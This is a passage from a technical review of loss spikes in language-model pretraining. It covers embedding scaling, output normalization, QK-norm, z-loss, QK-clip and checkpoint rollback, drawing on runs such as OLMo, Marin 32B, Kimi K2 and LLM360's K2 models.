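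They then derived a limit on how much a feed-forward block can magnify a gradient. It applies to models that normalize each block's input and add the block's output to a shortcut, the path that carries the vector forward unchanged:

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\text{ffn}}}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the block's two weight matrices, $d_{\text{ffn}}$ is its inner width, and $\sigma_x$ is now the standard deviation of the vector on the shortcut. The derivation treats the activation function as the identity, but Takase and colleagues report the same conclusion for ReLU and SwiGLU.

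For a model with a width of 2,048, an inner width of 8,192, 24 layers and starting weights like those of the 104B trial, $\sigma_1 = 0.0140$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.0020$, and the numerator is 0.52. The embeddings also start with a standard deviation of 0.0140, so the limit for the first block is $1 + 0.52/0.0140$, or about 38. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt{2048}$ raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the limit to 1.8. The original 2017 transformer included this multiplication, but later implementations dropped it.

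The formula may also explain why larger models spike more. Under this scheme, wider models start with smaller embeddings while the numerator stays the same, so the limit rises.

Takase and colleagues tested four versions of models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The loss spiked in the standard version and in one that cut the gradient reaching the embeddings to a tenth. That remedy came from an earlier project and leaves the vectors on the shortcut as small as before. The two versions that enlarged those vectors, by multiplying the embeddings or by normalizing them as BLOOM did, had no spikes. At 1.7 billion parameters, both reached a perplexity of 21.29 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22.58 for the standard version.

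At 13 billion parameters, the standard version failed at a learning rate of 0.0003. Its loss began to rise around step 10,000, and its gradients soon became too large for training to continue. The version with multiplied embeddings trained normally at that rate and reached a perplexity of 14.47. At 0.0001, both versions were stable and reached about the same perplexity (15.12 for the standard version, 15.25 with multiplied embeddings), so the larger embeddings helped only by making the higher rate usable.

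The theory covers only the first step of training, but the 13B model failed thousands of steps later. The OLMo experiment helps fill that gap because it tracked the embeddings during training. Starting with large embeddings doesn't protect a run if weight decay later shrinks them.

### Normalizing the outputs

OLMo 2 moved the normalization from each block's input to its output:

$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h))$$

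RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned scales. Those scales now set the size of what the attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks add to the shortcut, whatever the blocks' weights are. The earlier models used layer normalization without learned scales, but switching to RMSNorm made no difference in Ai2's tests. Walsh and colleagues measured the effect of the normalization's new position together with that of QK-norm, which normalizes queries and keys inside the attention block.

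| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of 0.02 in every layer | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| No weight decay on embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |
| Normalized outputs together with QK-norm | 0.108 | 0.069 |

The scores can't be used to rank the remedies, because each test had its own baseline and the team deliberately made the first baseline unstable. The last difference is also small, at four fewer flagged steps per 10,000, which could be a single short spike.

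OLMo 2 seems to meet neither of the conditions that Takase and colleagues recommend. Its embeddings are initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, far below 1, and the initial values of its output matrices are not scaled down for depth. In Takase and colleagues' experiments, a scheme without that scaling failed to prevent spikes, but Walsh and colleagues improved stability by removing it.

The position of the normalization may resolve the conflict. In OLMo 2, the first attention block adds a vector with entries of about 1 to an embedding with entries of about 0.02. The shortcut is large from then on, so only the first block has a small input to magnify. Normalizing a block's output also cancels any constant factor in the matrix before it, so shrinking the output matrices would no longer make the block's contribution smaller. A team that copies only the starting weights or only the position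 of the normalization may therefore get a different result.

### Lowering epsilon

Walsh and colleagues also lowered Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$. In a model with 7 billion weights and a gradient norm of 1.0, the root-mean-square gradient per weight is $1/\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about $1.2\times10^{-5}$. That is barely larger than the old $\epsilon$, which was therefore damping the updates to most of the model.

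The larger $\epsilon$ also made Adam's steps more sensitive to a slow rise in all the gradients, because Adam cancels out such a rise only when $\epsilon$ is small compared with the gradients. For a weight with steady, average-sized gradients, a rise in the gradient norm from 0.2 to 0.4 would lengthen the step by about two thirds with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, but would hardly change it with $10^{-8}$. OLMo-0424's rising gradient norm may therefore have lengthened its steps, which could be one reason spikes became more frequent.

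With the full set of changes, OLMo 2 trained normally at peak learning rates of 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0012, up to four times the 7B model's 0.0003. At 0.003, the loss spiked several times during warmup and did not fully recover. The higher stable rates brought little benefit, since they ended at nearly the same loss as 0.0003 once the team had lowered the rate to zero.

### Bad data or a vulnerable model

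Masking repeated text reduced spikes without changing the model, and a new initialization reduced them without cleaning the text. Both results would make sense if a spike requires both a trigger in the data and a model in a vulnerable state. But the OLMo tests don't show how much bad data a stable model can tolerate, or whether clean data would prevent spikes in an unstable one.

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran controlled experiments on how noisy data affects training stability. They mixed random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps, so spikes that recovered sooner didn't count. Without added noise, no run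 diverged at any model size.

With noise, many did. In a model with 540 million parameters, none of the 20 runs diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and all of them did at 70%. The kind of noise mattered as well:

- Noise drawn from only five different tokens did the most damage, and noise drawn from the whole 200,000-token vocabulary did much less.
- It made almost no difference whether the five tokens were common or rare in the clean text.
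- Inserting noise between real tokens was worse than overwriting them.

A high loss on the noise itself can't explain this pattern. The best possible loss on random text is 1.6 with five equally likely tokens and 12.2 with 200,000, yet noise drawn from fewer tokens destabilized training more. The result also explains why an earlier study disagreed. Jinghan Ru and colleagues found no spikes or divergence from noise, but they had drawn their noise from the full vocabulary.

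Like the repeated n-grams in OLMo's data, five-token noise has few distinct tokens, but it is unpredictable, whereas a repeated phrase becomes easy to predict. The study therefore supports Ai2's suspicion of low-variety text, though it did not test the passages Ai2 removed.

Adding layers raised the divergence rate sharply, while widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters changed it only a little. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs with 5% noise and in none of 20 on clean text. If noise had no effect, all three failures would still fall in the noisy group about 12% of the time, so the steady rise in divergence with noise and depth across the other settings is stronger evidence.

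Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to tell whether noisy data or an excessive learning rate had caused a run to diverge. At step 1,000, settings that diverged because of a high learning rate had attention scores above about 4,000, while those that diverged because of noise had scores between about 1,800 and 4,000. The weights also grew with the learning rate but not with the noise. The two thresholds held across model sizes, but they depend on when the scores are measured. The earlier work on high learning rates used a threshold of 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of longer runs. Another team would have to find its own cutoffs before using the scores to diagnose a divergence.

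Noisy data made runs diverge only if the model's design let attention scores grow. With QK-norm, which limits that growth, no run diverged at any noise level, even 70%. Without it, runs with the same design and the same share of noise could diverge under one seed and train normally under another, much as Twin-2T spiked and its sibling did not.

Cleaning the data was still worthwhile, because among the runs that stayed stable, those with more noise had a higher loss on the clean tokens. The study is of limited use for understanding spikes, because it left out spikes that recovered and its noise levels were mostly far above those likely in a filtered corpus.

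The OLMo 2 recipe has also remained stable with altered data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes retraining the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with several experiments inserted into the training text. The loss and gradient norm had no significant spikes, and the loss closely followed that of the original run.

### Settings that later models kept

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters and kept the main architectural changes (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The z-loss in the table is a small penalty on the model's output scores.

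| Setting | First OLMo | OLMo-0424 | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | On inputs | On inputs | On outputs | On outputs |
| Queries and keys | No limit | Capped at 8 | QK-norm | QK-norm |
| Weight of z-loss | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay on embeddings | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Unlike OLMo 2, OLMoE, which Ai2 released two months earlier, applied weight decay to its embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) explains that the team decayed all parameters for simplicity. The model had the same pretraining data as OLMo 2 and already used QK-norm, so decaying the embeddings does not by itself make a model untrainable.

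The lower $\epsilon$ remains in Ai2's training code, at least as others use it. *The COUNT* (2026) lists $10^{-8}$ for its models built with that code. Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model from March 2026, replaces part of the transformer with a recurrent network. According to its model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, it also follows the Olmo 3 training setup, except for the learning-rate schedule and the data mixture.

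Recent Olmo models also use an optimizer that skips any step with an abnormally high gradient norm. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which compares models trained on the Olmo 3 recipe, reports that the optimizer skips steps very rarely. OPEN-1B had a similar rule, which skipped five steps whenever the norm exceeded 5, and it took effect twice in more than 80,000 steps. A skipped step doesn't update the weights, so the spike it might have caused never appears on the loss curve, which makes the gradient norm a better record of instability in these models than the loss.

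Spikes are still possible with the recipe. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes growing attention scores and eventual gradient spikes in models that used Olmo 3's form of QK-norm, which normalizes all of a layer's attention heads together.

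## Keeping attention scores and output scores from growing

A language model's attention scores determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and its output scores determine the probability it gives to each possible next token. Both kinds of score can drift for thousands of steps while the loss still looks normal, and training can diverge if either drifts too far. QK-norm limits attention scores, and z-loss keeps output scores from drifting. Experiments on small models show that both methods work at high learning rates. The Marin 32B run is an example of adding QK-norm to a large model that had already become unstable.

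### How attention collapses onto one token

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes an attention score, $q \cdot k/\sqrt d$, for every earlier token. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights depend on the differences between scores, so multiplying every score by the same number makes the weights more uneven:

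| Original score | Weight | Weight with scores × 10 | Weight with scores × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.9997 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.118 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.006 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |

The ranking of the tokens hasn't changed, but the head has gone from blending four tokens to reading one.

A head in this state is hard to train. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which for the top token falls from 0.23 to 0.0003 in the example, so the scores receive almost no gradient. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small change in the scores moves most of the weight from one to the other. The gradient for a query is also proportional to the keys, so large keys magnify it. *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that gradients in a diverging 830-million-parameter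 model exploded at the layer that computes queries and keys.

Attention scores can grow quickly because they depend on both the query and key weight matrices. If both matrices double in size, the scores quadruple. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, found evidence that the growth comes from queries and keys getting longer, not from them pointing in more similar directions.

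Large attention scores don't always cause trouble. *QK-Clip*, an unofficial translation of a blog post, notes that a model might lose only one useful head, although gradient spikes and collapse are also possible. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum score of about 4,800 in the finished model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with scores above 100 in 26 to 28 heads. Further training barely changed the maximum. Continued growth in a score is therefore a better warning sign than a high score alone.

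### How output scores drift

At the end of the model, another softmax turns the output scores $y_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Subtracting the same number from every score shrinks $e^{y_i}$ and $Z$ by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −98, −99 and −100. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities, so minimizing it does not push the model toward either set of scores.

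Rounding can erase small differences between large scores. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so a program that stores the scores in bf16 would round both −98.2 and −98.0 to −98. Wortsman and colleagues saw output scores become very negative in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.1. This kind of divergence came toward the end of training, much later than the problems caused by attention scores.

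### How QK-norm and z-loss work

QK-norm normalizes each query and key before computing their product:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Norm}(q_i)\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(k_j)}{\sqrt d}$$

Google researchers used query-key normalization in 2023 to stabilize a 22-billion-parameter image model. With RMSNorm and no learned scales, every normalized query and key has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is its dimension. The attention score, which is their dot product divided by $\sqrt d$, therefore stays between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. For $d = 128$, the limit is about 11.3, however large the weight matrices become.

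Most versions of QK-norm multiply the normalized queries and keys by learned scales, which can raise the limit that normalization sets on their product. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on a self-driving car model, reports a maximum query–key product of 5,125 in a vision network with QK-norm. Learned scales are the most likely explanation for such a large value.

It also matters whether the program normalizes each head separately or all the heads in a layer together. Joint normalization fixes only their combined size. In a layer with 32 heads and $d = 128$, one head could in principle account for all of that size and reach a score of $32 \times 11.3$, or about 362, even without learned scales. In the models of the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, a few heads came to dominate under joint normalization, and normalizing each head separately consistently stopped the growth. The runs with the problem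 used Muon, a newer optimizer that gives each weight matrix an update of about equal size in every direction.

z-loss adds a small penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2$$

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, $\log Z$ is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006. For the scores −98, −99 and −100, $\log Z$ is −97.6 and the penalty is 0.95, which is larger than the total loss of some finished models. The penalty's gradient for score $y_i$ is $2 \times 10^{-4}\, p_i \log Z$, so the penalty raises the scores when $\log Z$ is negative and lowers them when it is positive. PaLM's developers introduced this penalty in 2022.

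### Small models at high learning rates

To study failures of large models without the expense of training them, Wortsman and colleagues trained small transformers for 100,000 steps at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Both instabilities appeared at the high rates, even though the runs used $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and gradient clipping at 1.0.

They summarized each set of runs with a measure called learning-rate sensitivity:

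$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\min(\ell(\eta),\ \ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final validation loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, and $\ell^*$ is the lowest final loss across all the rates. If a model starts at a loss of 10.4, reaches 3.0 at five of the seven rates, and diverges at the other two, its sensitivity is $2 \times 7.4/7$, or about 2.1. A model that reached the same final loss at all seven rates would score zero.

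Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones did. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Without weight decay, output scores diverged at every model size tested, and z-loss fixed this. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

A longer warmup made models less sensitive to the learning rate but did not replace QK-norm. Adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than widening the models did. µParam, a method for keeping the best learning rate constant as models get wider, did not remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates.

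The researchers also used smaller models to predict a failure in a larger one. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 at step 2,000 eventually diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models' scores and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its maximum score was close to the predicted one.

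The experiments concern slow divergence, which Wortsman and colleagues explicitly distinguish from fast loss spikes. They also use a high learning rate in a small model as a stand-in for scale, and large runs may fail in ways that this setup does not reproduce.

Rybakov and colleagues repeated the approach with an 830M model and compared more remedies. One was soft capping, which replaces each score $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$ to keep it between $-c$ and $c$. They used $c = 50$.

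| Remedy | Highest rate that converged | Next rate tested, which diverged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Halving all attention scores | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Soft capping | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| QK-norm | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| QK-norm, plus normalized outputs of two other layers | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| QK-norm with soft capping | 0.060 | 0.080 |

Normalizing more layers gave no further improvement, which suggests that queries and keys were the main source of the divergence. Each result comes from one random seed, and the learning rates tested were far apart, so small differences between remedies could be due to chance.

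The team also trained some of the models on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003. QK-norm lowered perplexity from 11.19 to 10.84, while soft capping left it about the same, at 11.24. QK-norm may therefore be worth using even when training is stable, at least at short context lengths.

### The Marin 32B run

Marin planned its 32B model as a larger version of a stable 8B model. The 32B model used a Llama-style design with 64 layers and no QK-norm, batches of about 33.5 million tokens, and a peak learning rate of 0.0007. The baseline included z-loss with the usual weight of 0.0001. Trial runs at 22B and 70B had also been stable without QK-norm.

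The 32B model spiked more often than those runs, but the loss recovered quickly. Some outsiders who saw the public loss curve told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. The team kept going, partly because the model was well ahead of the 8B one for the same compute. This comparison was weak reassurance, since the training data and batch size also differed.

The team tried several changes before the one that worked:

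| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Gradient clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Clipping of unusually large updates | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Not given | Skipping of steps with unusually large updates | Spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuilt history of update sizes | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
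| Restart from 80,000 | Muon in place of AdamW | Lower loss at first, then a lasting rise |
| Restart from 80,000 | QK-norm added | Spikes stopped |

The normal gradient norm was about 0.2, and the team noticed that much larger norms often came before a spike. They did not report how long before, so the observation is compatible with *K2-Horizon*, where only the last ten steps gave a signal. A threshold of 0.2 also clips many ordinary steps.

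In Marin's training, jumps in update size always came before jumps in the gradient norm or the loss, which made update clipping look promising. Marin's filter tracked the average update size over 128 steps and clipped any update more than two standard deviations above that average. With normally distributed noise, that would affect about one step in 44. StableAdamW uses a different rule, so Marin's experience does not show that StableAdamW would have failed too.

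The Marin team accidentally turned off update clipping between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, and suspects that this made the instability worse. Around step 80,000, the run had a small loss spike that the team calls the "Bad Spike", and the loss did not return to its previous plateau. Skipping the step that caused the spike did not help.

The team seeded the first restart with update sizes from the last good checkpoint to give the clipping filter a sensible baseline. Because new spikes appeared, the team suspected the problem was in the weights and not in the optimizer's state. The Muon trial was less informative because the team had not had time to tune it. It used a higher learning rate of 0.002 with a schedule designed for Adam, and Muon can make attention scores grow faster.

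The team then moved the weights from step 80,000 into Qwen3's architecture, which had the same dimensions but added QK-norm. They kept the optimizer's state and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at the switch because the attention heads had learned to work with unnormalized queries and keys. The loss recovered after 6.5 billion tokens according to a report written during the run, or about 10 billion according to the retrospective. The recovery therefore took between 200 and 300 steps and less than 0.2% of the tokens used for the final model. The spikes did not return in the remaining 80,000 steps of pretraining.

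This is strong evidence for QK-norm from a single run. The renewed warmup could explain brief stability, but not stability that lasted tens of thousands of steps, and the earlier restart from the same step had failed without QK-norm. However, Marin's retrospective gives no attention scores, so their growth is inferred from QK-norm's success. The team also notes that Llama 3's developers trained much larger models without QK-norm, so other settings might have worked if chosen from the start.

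A later change in Marin's loss curve was unrelated to instability. Near step 190,000, during a final phase with a falling learning rate, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there. On the training curve alone, this would have looked like a spike that failed to recover, but the validation losses did not change. The team traced the shift to its shuffling method, which stepped through the data at a fixed interval and could leave similar documents together. When the team repeated the phase from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and a cleaner mix of mathematical text, the shift disappeared.

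### Controlled tests of a rescue in mid-run

Marin could not repeat its rescue with different seeds, but *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), which studies attention collapse in low-precision training, ran a similar test with two seeds on a smaller scale. In one comparison, it applied different remedies at the same step of a failing run. Clipping that acted on the queries and keys restored training with both seeds, and the final losses were 3.67 and 3.70. A remedy applied inside the softmax did not restore training, and those runs ended at 6.45 and 8.07.

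Limiting the scores inside the softmax rescued training when backpropagation included the limit's derivative, which damped the gradients reaching the queries and keys. It seems important to limit what the queries and keys learn, not just the weights that come out of the softmax. Two seeds are too few to measure how reliably this rescues training.

### QK-clip in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot used the Muon optimizer because, in earlier tests, models learned more from the same amount of text with Muon than with AdamW. But in a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, attention scores quickly passed 1,000.

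QK-norm did not suit the model's form of attention, which saves memory by never computing the full keys when the finished model generates text. Moonshot also rejected soft capping, because the products of queries and keys can keep growing underneath the cap. It introduced QK-clip instead, which shrinks the weights themselves. After each update, the program finds the largest score $S^h$ that each head $h$ produced in the batch. If $S^h$ is above a threshold $\tau$, it computes

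$$\gamma_h = \frac{\tau}{S^h}$$

and changes that head's query and key matrices to

$$W_q^h \leftarrow \gamma_h^{\alpha}\,W_q^h, \qquad W_k^h \leftarrow \gamma_h^{1-\alpha}\,W_k^h$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is normally 0.5, which splits the reduction equally between the query and key matrices. With $\tau = 100$ and a maximum score of 400, $\gamma$ is 0.25, so the program halves both matrices and the same input would now give a score of 100. It doesn't change heads below the threshold. In Kimi K2's attention, all heads share the part of the key that carries position information, so the program leaves that part unchanged and applies the whole factor $\gamma_h$ to the matching part of the query.

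Kimi K2 used QK-clip with a threshold of 100. In its first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads exceeded the threshold at least once. After that, every head stayed below it and QK-clip had no further effect. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, even a threshold of 30 made almost no difference to the loss.

*Kimi K2* also offers a hypothesis for why Muon is prone to this problem. Adam's updates are concentrated in a few directions, while Muon's cover all of them equally. A Muon update is therefore more likely to reinforce a direction in which the weight matrix is already large, and the growth compounds when the query and key matrices are multiplied. QK-norm may be enough to prevent this in small models trained with Muon, since *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found no runaway growth in a 160M model with normalized queries and keys.

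Other projects have had to adapt the formula. Many models save memory by letting several query heads share one key matrix. If four heads share a matrix and the rule halves it once for each head, its weights shrink to a sixteenth of their original values. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the shared key weights shrank toward zero in early experiments, so its developers changed how they divided the reduction between queries and keys. They also took the maximum scores from calculations the attention program already performed, so monitoring added almost no computation. NVIDIA now includes the method in a standard training library, as *core.optimizer.qk_clip*, and recommends it for Muon.

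DriveZero used QK-clip with a threshold of 1,000 for its vision network. The developers report that QK-clip removed loss spikes, and it kept the maximum query-key product at 995. Converting the trained network to fp16 introduced an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.032 for the version with QK-norm.

### Reports of spike-free training

Moonshot says that Kimi K2 had no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens. It published a loss curve that omits the very beginning of training but otherwise shows every step without smoothing. The curve is better evidence than the claim alone, but small spikes are harder to see in a plot than in a log. The plot's vertical axis runs from 1.3 to 2.0, and a noisy line at that scale could easily hide a rise of 0.06, which was enough for the detector to flag a spike in the largest K2-Horizon model.

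The claim is self-reported, with no public log of every step to check it against. It also doesn't show that QK-clip prevented any spikes, because Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without it. Marin's record is more useful because outsiders can examine its training metrics and compare the run before and after the change.

### What the remedies cost

z-loss seems to have little cost. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes that it is not harmful and that it reduced exploding output scores late in training. But it addresses only one problem, and the 32B model spiked with z-loss in place from the start.

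QK-norm takes extra computation. *YuLan-Mini* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small test run took 4.79 hours with QK-norm and 3.87 hours without it, an increase of 24%. The same test shows a 5% increase for weight decay, which needs almost no computation, so the timings probably include some noise. A faster implementation could reduce the extra time. Hu and colleagues used smaller starting weights and one learned multiplier for each weight matrix instead of QK-norm.

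A less visible drawback of QK-norm is that it can weaken performance on long texts. Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026) compares 26 models of 7 billion parameters each, trained on the same data but with different attention designs. Ai2 trained each model on 140 billion tokens of shorter text, then extended it to contexts of 64,000 tokens. Of the four design choices tested, QK-norm had the largest individual effect on long-context scores. Removing it from the Olmo design raised the score on the HELMET benchmark by 6 points at 32,000 tokens, but that comparison also moved other normalization layers, so removing QK-norm may not account for the whole gain.

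The other three choices were sharing keys between heads, limiting most layers to nearby tokens, and pretraining on shorter sequences. Any one of the four choices had only a modest effect, but models that combined three or more scored up to 47% lower. The problem did not show up in training loss or short-text benchmarks, and more long-context training did not close the gap.

Ai2 found that models without QK-norm developed stronger attention sinks, tokens near the start of a text that receive a large share of attention whether or not they are relevant. Stronger sinks were associated with better long-context scores. Models with QK-norm also gave less attention to a fact hidden in a long document.

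The limit on attention scores may contribute to this. Suppose one token has to receive half of a head's attention and all the others score zero. Its score has to be $\ln 4095$, or about 8.3, among 4,096 tokens, and about 11.1 among 65,536 tokens. Without learned scales, the limit for $d = 128$ is about 11.3, so in the longer context the query and key would have to point in nearly the same direction. Learned scales or negative scores on the other tokens would make it easier for the token to receive half of the attention. Ai2 did not test this explanation.

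Normalizing each head separately controlled attention scores better in NCP-ArchPreview than normalizing all heads together, but it did slightly worse on long texts. A team that plans to extend its model to long contexts may therefore have to trade some long-context performance for more stable training. Marin had not extended its 32B model when it published its retrospective, so any such loss from the switch had not yet appeared.

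## Returning to an earlier checkpoint in the LLM360 runs

Marin ended its spikes by changing the model's architecture. Teams usually try a simpler fix first, resuming training from a checkpoint saved before the loss rose. The replay may get past that point without a spike, or it may spike again at almost the same step, as one K2-Horizon run did dozens of times. LLM360, the project behind Amber, CrystalCoder, K2-65B, K2-V2 and K2-Horizon, has published some of the most detailed records of such replays.

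### PaLM's batch skipping

The best-known version of the procedure comes from Google's work on PaLM in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), the 540-billion-parameter run had roughly 20 spikes, and the developers responded by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the data that had triggered it. The PaLM paper reports that they skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, which covered the text just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at that point.

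Google's developers also tested whether the skipped text caused the spikes. They trained again on the batches from around a spike, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike appeared, so the text can't be the whole cause. The success of skipping suggests that the text still played a part, but testing this requires a control run from the same checkpoint with nothing skipped, because some spikes do not return even when the team doesn't change the data.

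### What a resumed run restores

To continue exactly where it stopped, a run needs the weights, Adam's two running averages for every weight, the step number (which sets the learning rate), and its position in the training data. If the program restored all of these and its arithmetic never varied, the replay would repeat every step of the original run, including the spike. A restart with no other change can avoid the spike only because replays differ slightly from the original.

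Rounding is one source of difference. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs that share a calculation do not always add their results in the same order, and tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. *Every FLOP Counts* warns that when a team moves a run between types of hardware, minor precision errors also build up until the outcomes differ significantly.

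Using a different number of GPUs can change the calculation itself. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 halved the number of parallel workers during training but kept the total batch size the same, so each worker handled more of the small pieces that make up a batch. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) links this to a shift in the load-balancing loss, a penalty that keeps tokens evenly spread among the model's specialist subnetworks. The penalty depends on a running average within each step, and more pieces made that average more accurate.

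### Amber and CrystalCoder

Amber, one of LLM360's first two models, has 7 billion parameters. According to *LLM360* (2023), the team divided the training data into 360 chunks and saved the weights after each one, but did not save Adam's two averages. Both averages therefore restarted at zero whenever training resumed. Adam corrects for that start, so its first update moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, about four times the typical distance when gradients are mostly noise. A new warmup would have made those first steps smaller, but the paper mentions none. The K2-Horizon flagship also began its second phase without Adam's averages, but its team warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps.

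Amber's early checkpoints also lost precision because the program trained with 32-bit weights but saved them in bf16. Saving and reloading could shift a weight near 0.02 by up to 0.00006. The team expects that this reduced the model's accuracy somewhat.

The loss became NaN, an undefined value, in four of Amber's 360 data chunks. The team skipped those chunks, planning to return to them later, but they tended to produce NaN wherever in training they were used. PaLM's skipped batches, by contrast, did not cause spikes when used at a different point in training. Amber's result suggests that something in the text caused the problem, though the team also lists training precision and random states as possible causes and suspects the missing optimizer state. The team trained on the first four chunks a second time to complete the learning-rate schedule.

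*LLM360* mentions no spikes, restarts or skipped data for CrystalCoder, the project's 7B model for English and code. But it only summarizes that run, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the run was smooth.

### The two major spikes in K2-65B

Liu and colleagues kept training through K2-65B's benign loss spikes but returned to an earlier checkpoint after the malignant ones, which were wide and damaged the model. Two of the malignant spikes were major.

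According to the notes LLM360 (2024) released with the checkpoints, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team went back to checkpoint 160, and training returned to normal. On the new branch, a second spike began at checkpoint 186 and lasted about eight checkpoints.

These episodes are very long when measured in steps. The main stage spread 1.4 trillion tokens over 360 checkpoints, so one interval covers about 3.9 billion tokens, or 930 steps. Thirty-four intervals are about 32,000 steps, and eight are about 7,400. These lengths are hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Liu and colleagues write that they let training continue for "a few steps" after each spike. Both counts also end at checkpoint 194 (160 + 34 and 186 + 8), so they may measure how far the team trained each branch rather than how long the loss stayed high. The model card for the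 first spike, also from LLM360 (2024), lists every second checkpoint from 160 to 178, so that branch ran for at least about 17,000 steps, whether or not the loss stayed high.

Neither the paper nor the notes specify whether the replay from checkpoint 160 used the same text. It probably did, because LLM360 published a single data sequence with one chunk per checkpoint, and every spiked checkpoint has a normal counterpart. If so, the model trained on the same chunks twice from the same starting point, and the loss spiked only once.

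### The K2-V2 monitor

For K2-V2, the team automated the decision to go back. The monitor in *K2-V2* works as follows:

1. After each step, take the most recent $w$ losses.
2. Check whether the lowest of them is above a floor, $T_{\min}$.
3. Check whether the highest of them is above a peak, $T_{\max}$.
4. If both are true, stop the run and resume from the last saved checkpoint.

With a checkpoint every $I$ steps, the run resumes from

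$$t_{\text{rollback}} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_{\text{spike}}}{I} \right\rfloor \times I$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A more sensitive version of the test, with a shorter window and lower thresholds, only sends the engineers a message. In one case, near step 464,000, the monitor caught a severe spike immediately, restarted the job and notified the team.

According to *K2-Horizon*, the flagship's monitor uses a window of ten steps, a floor of 0.97 and a peak of 1.2, with a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The made-up series below uses the same thresholds with a window of four steps. All losses before step 1,244 are 0.90.

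| Step | Loss | Lowest of last four | Highest of last four | Resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,244 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| 1,245 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.60 | No |
| 1,246 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.60 | No |
| 1,247 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.60 | No |
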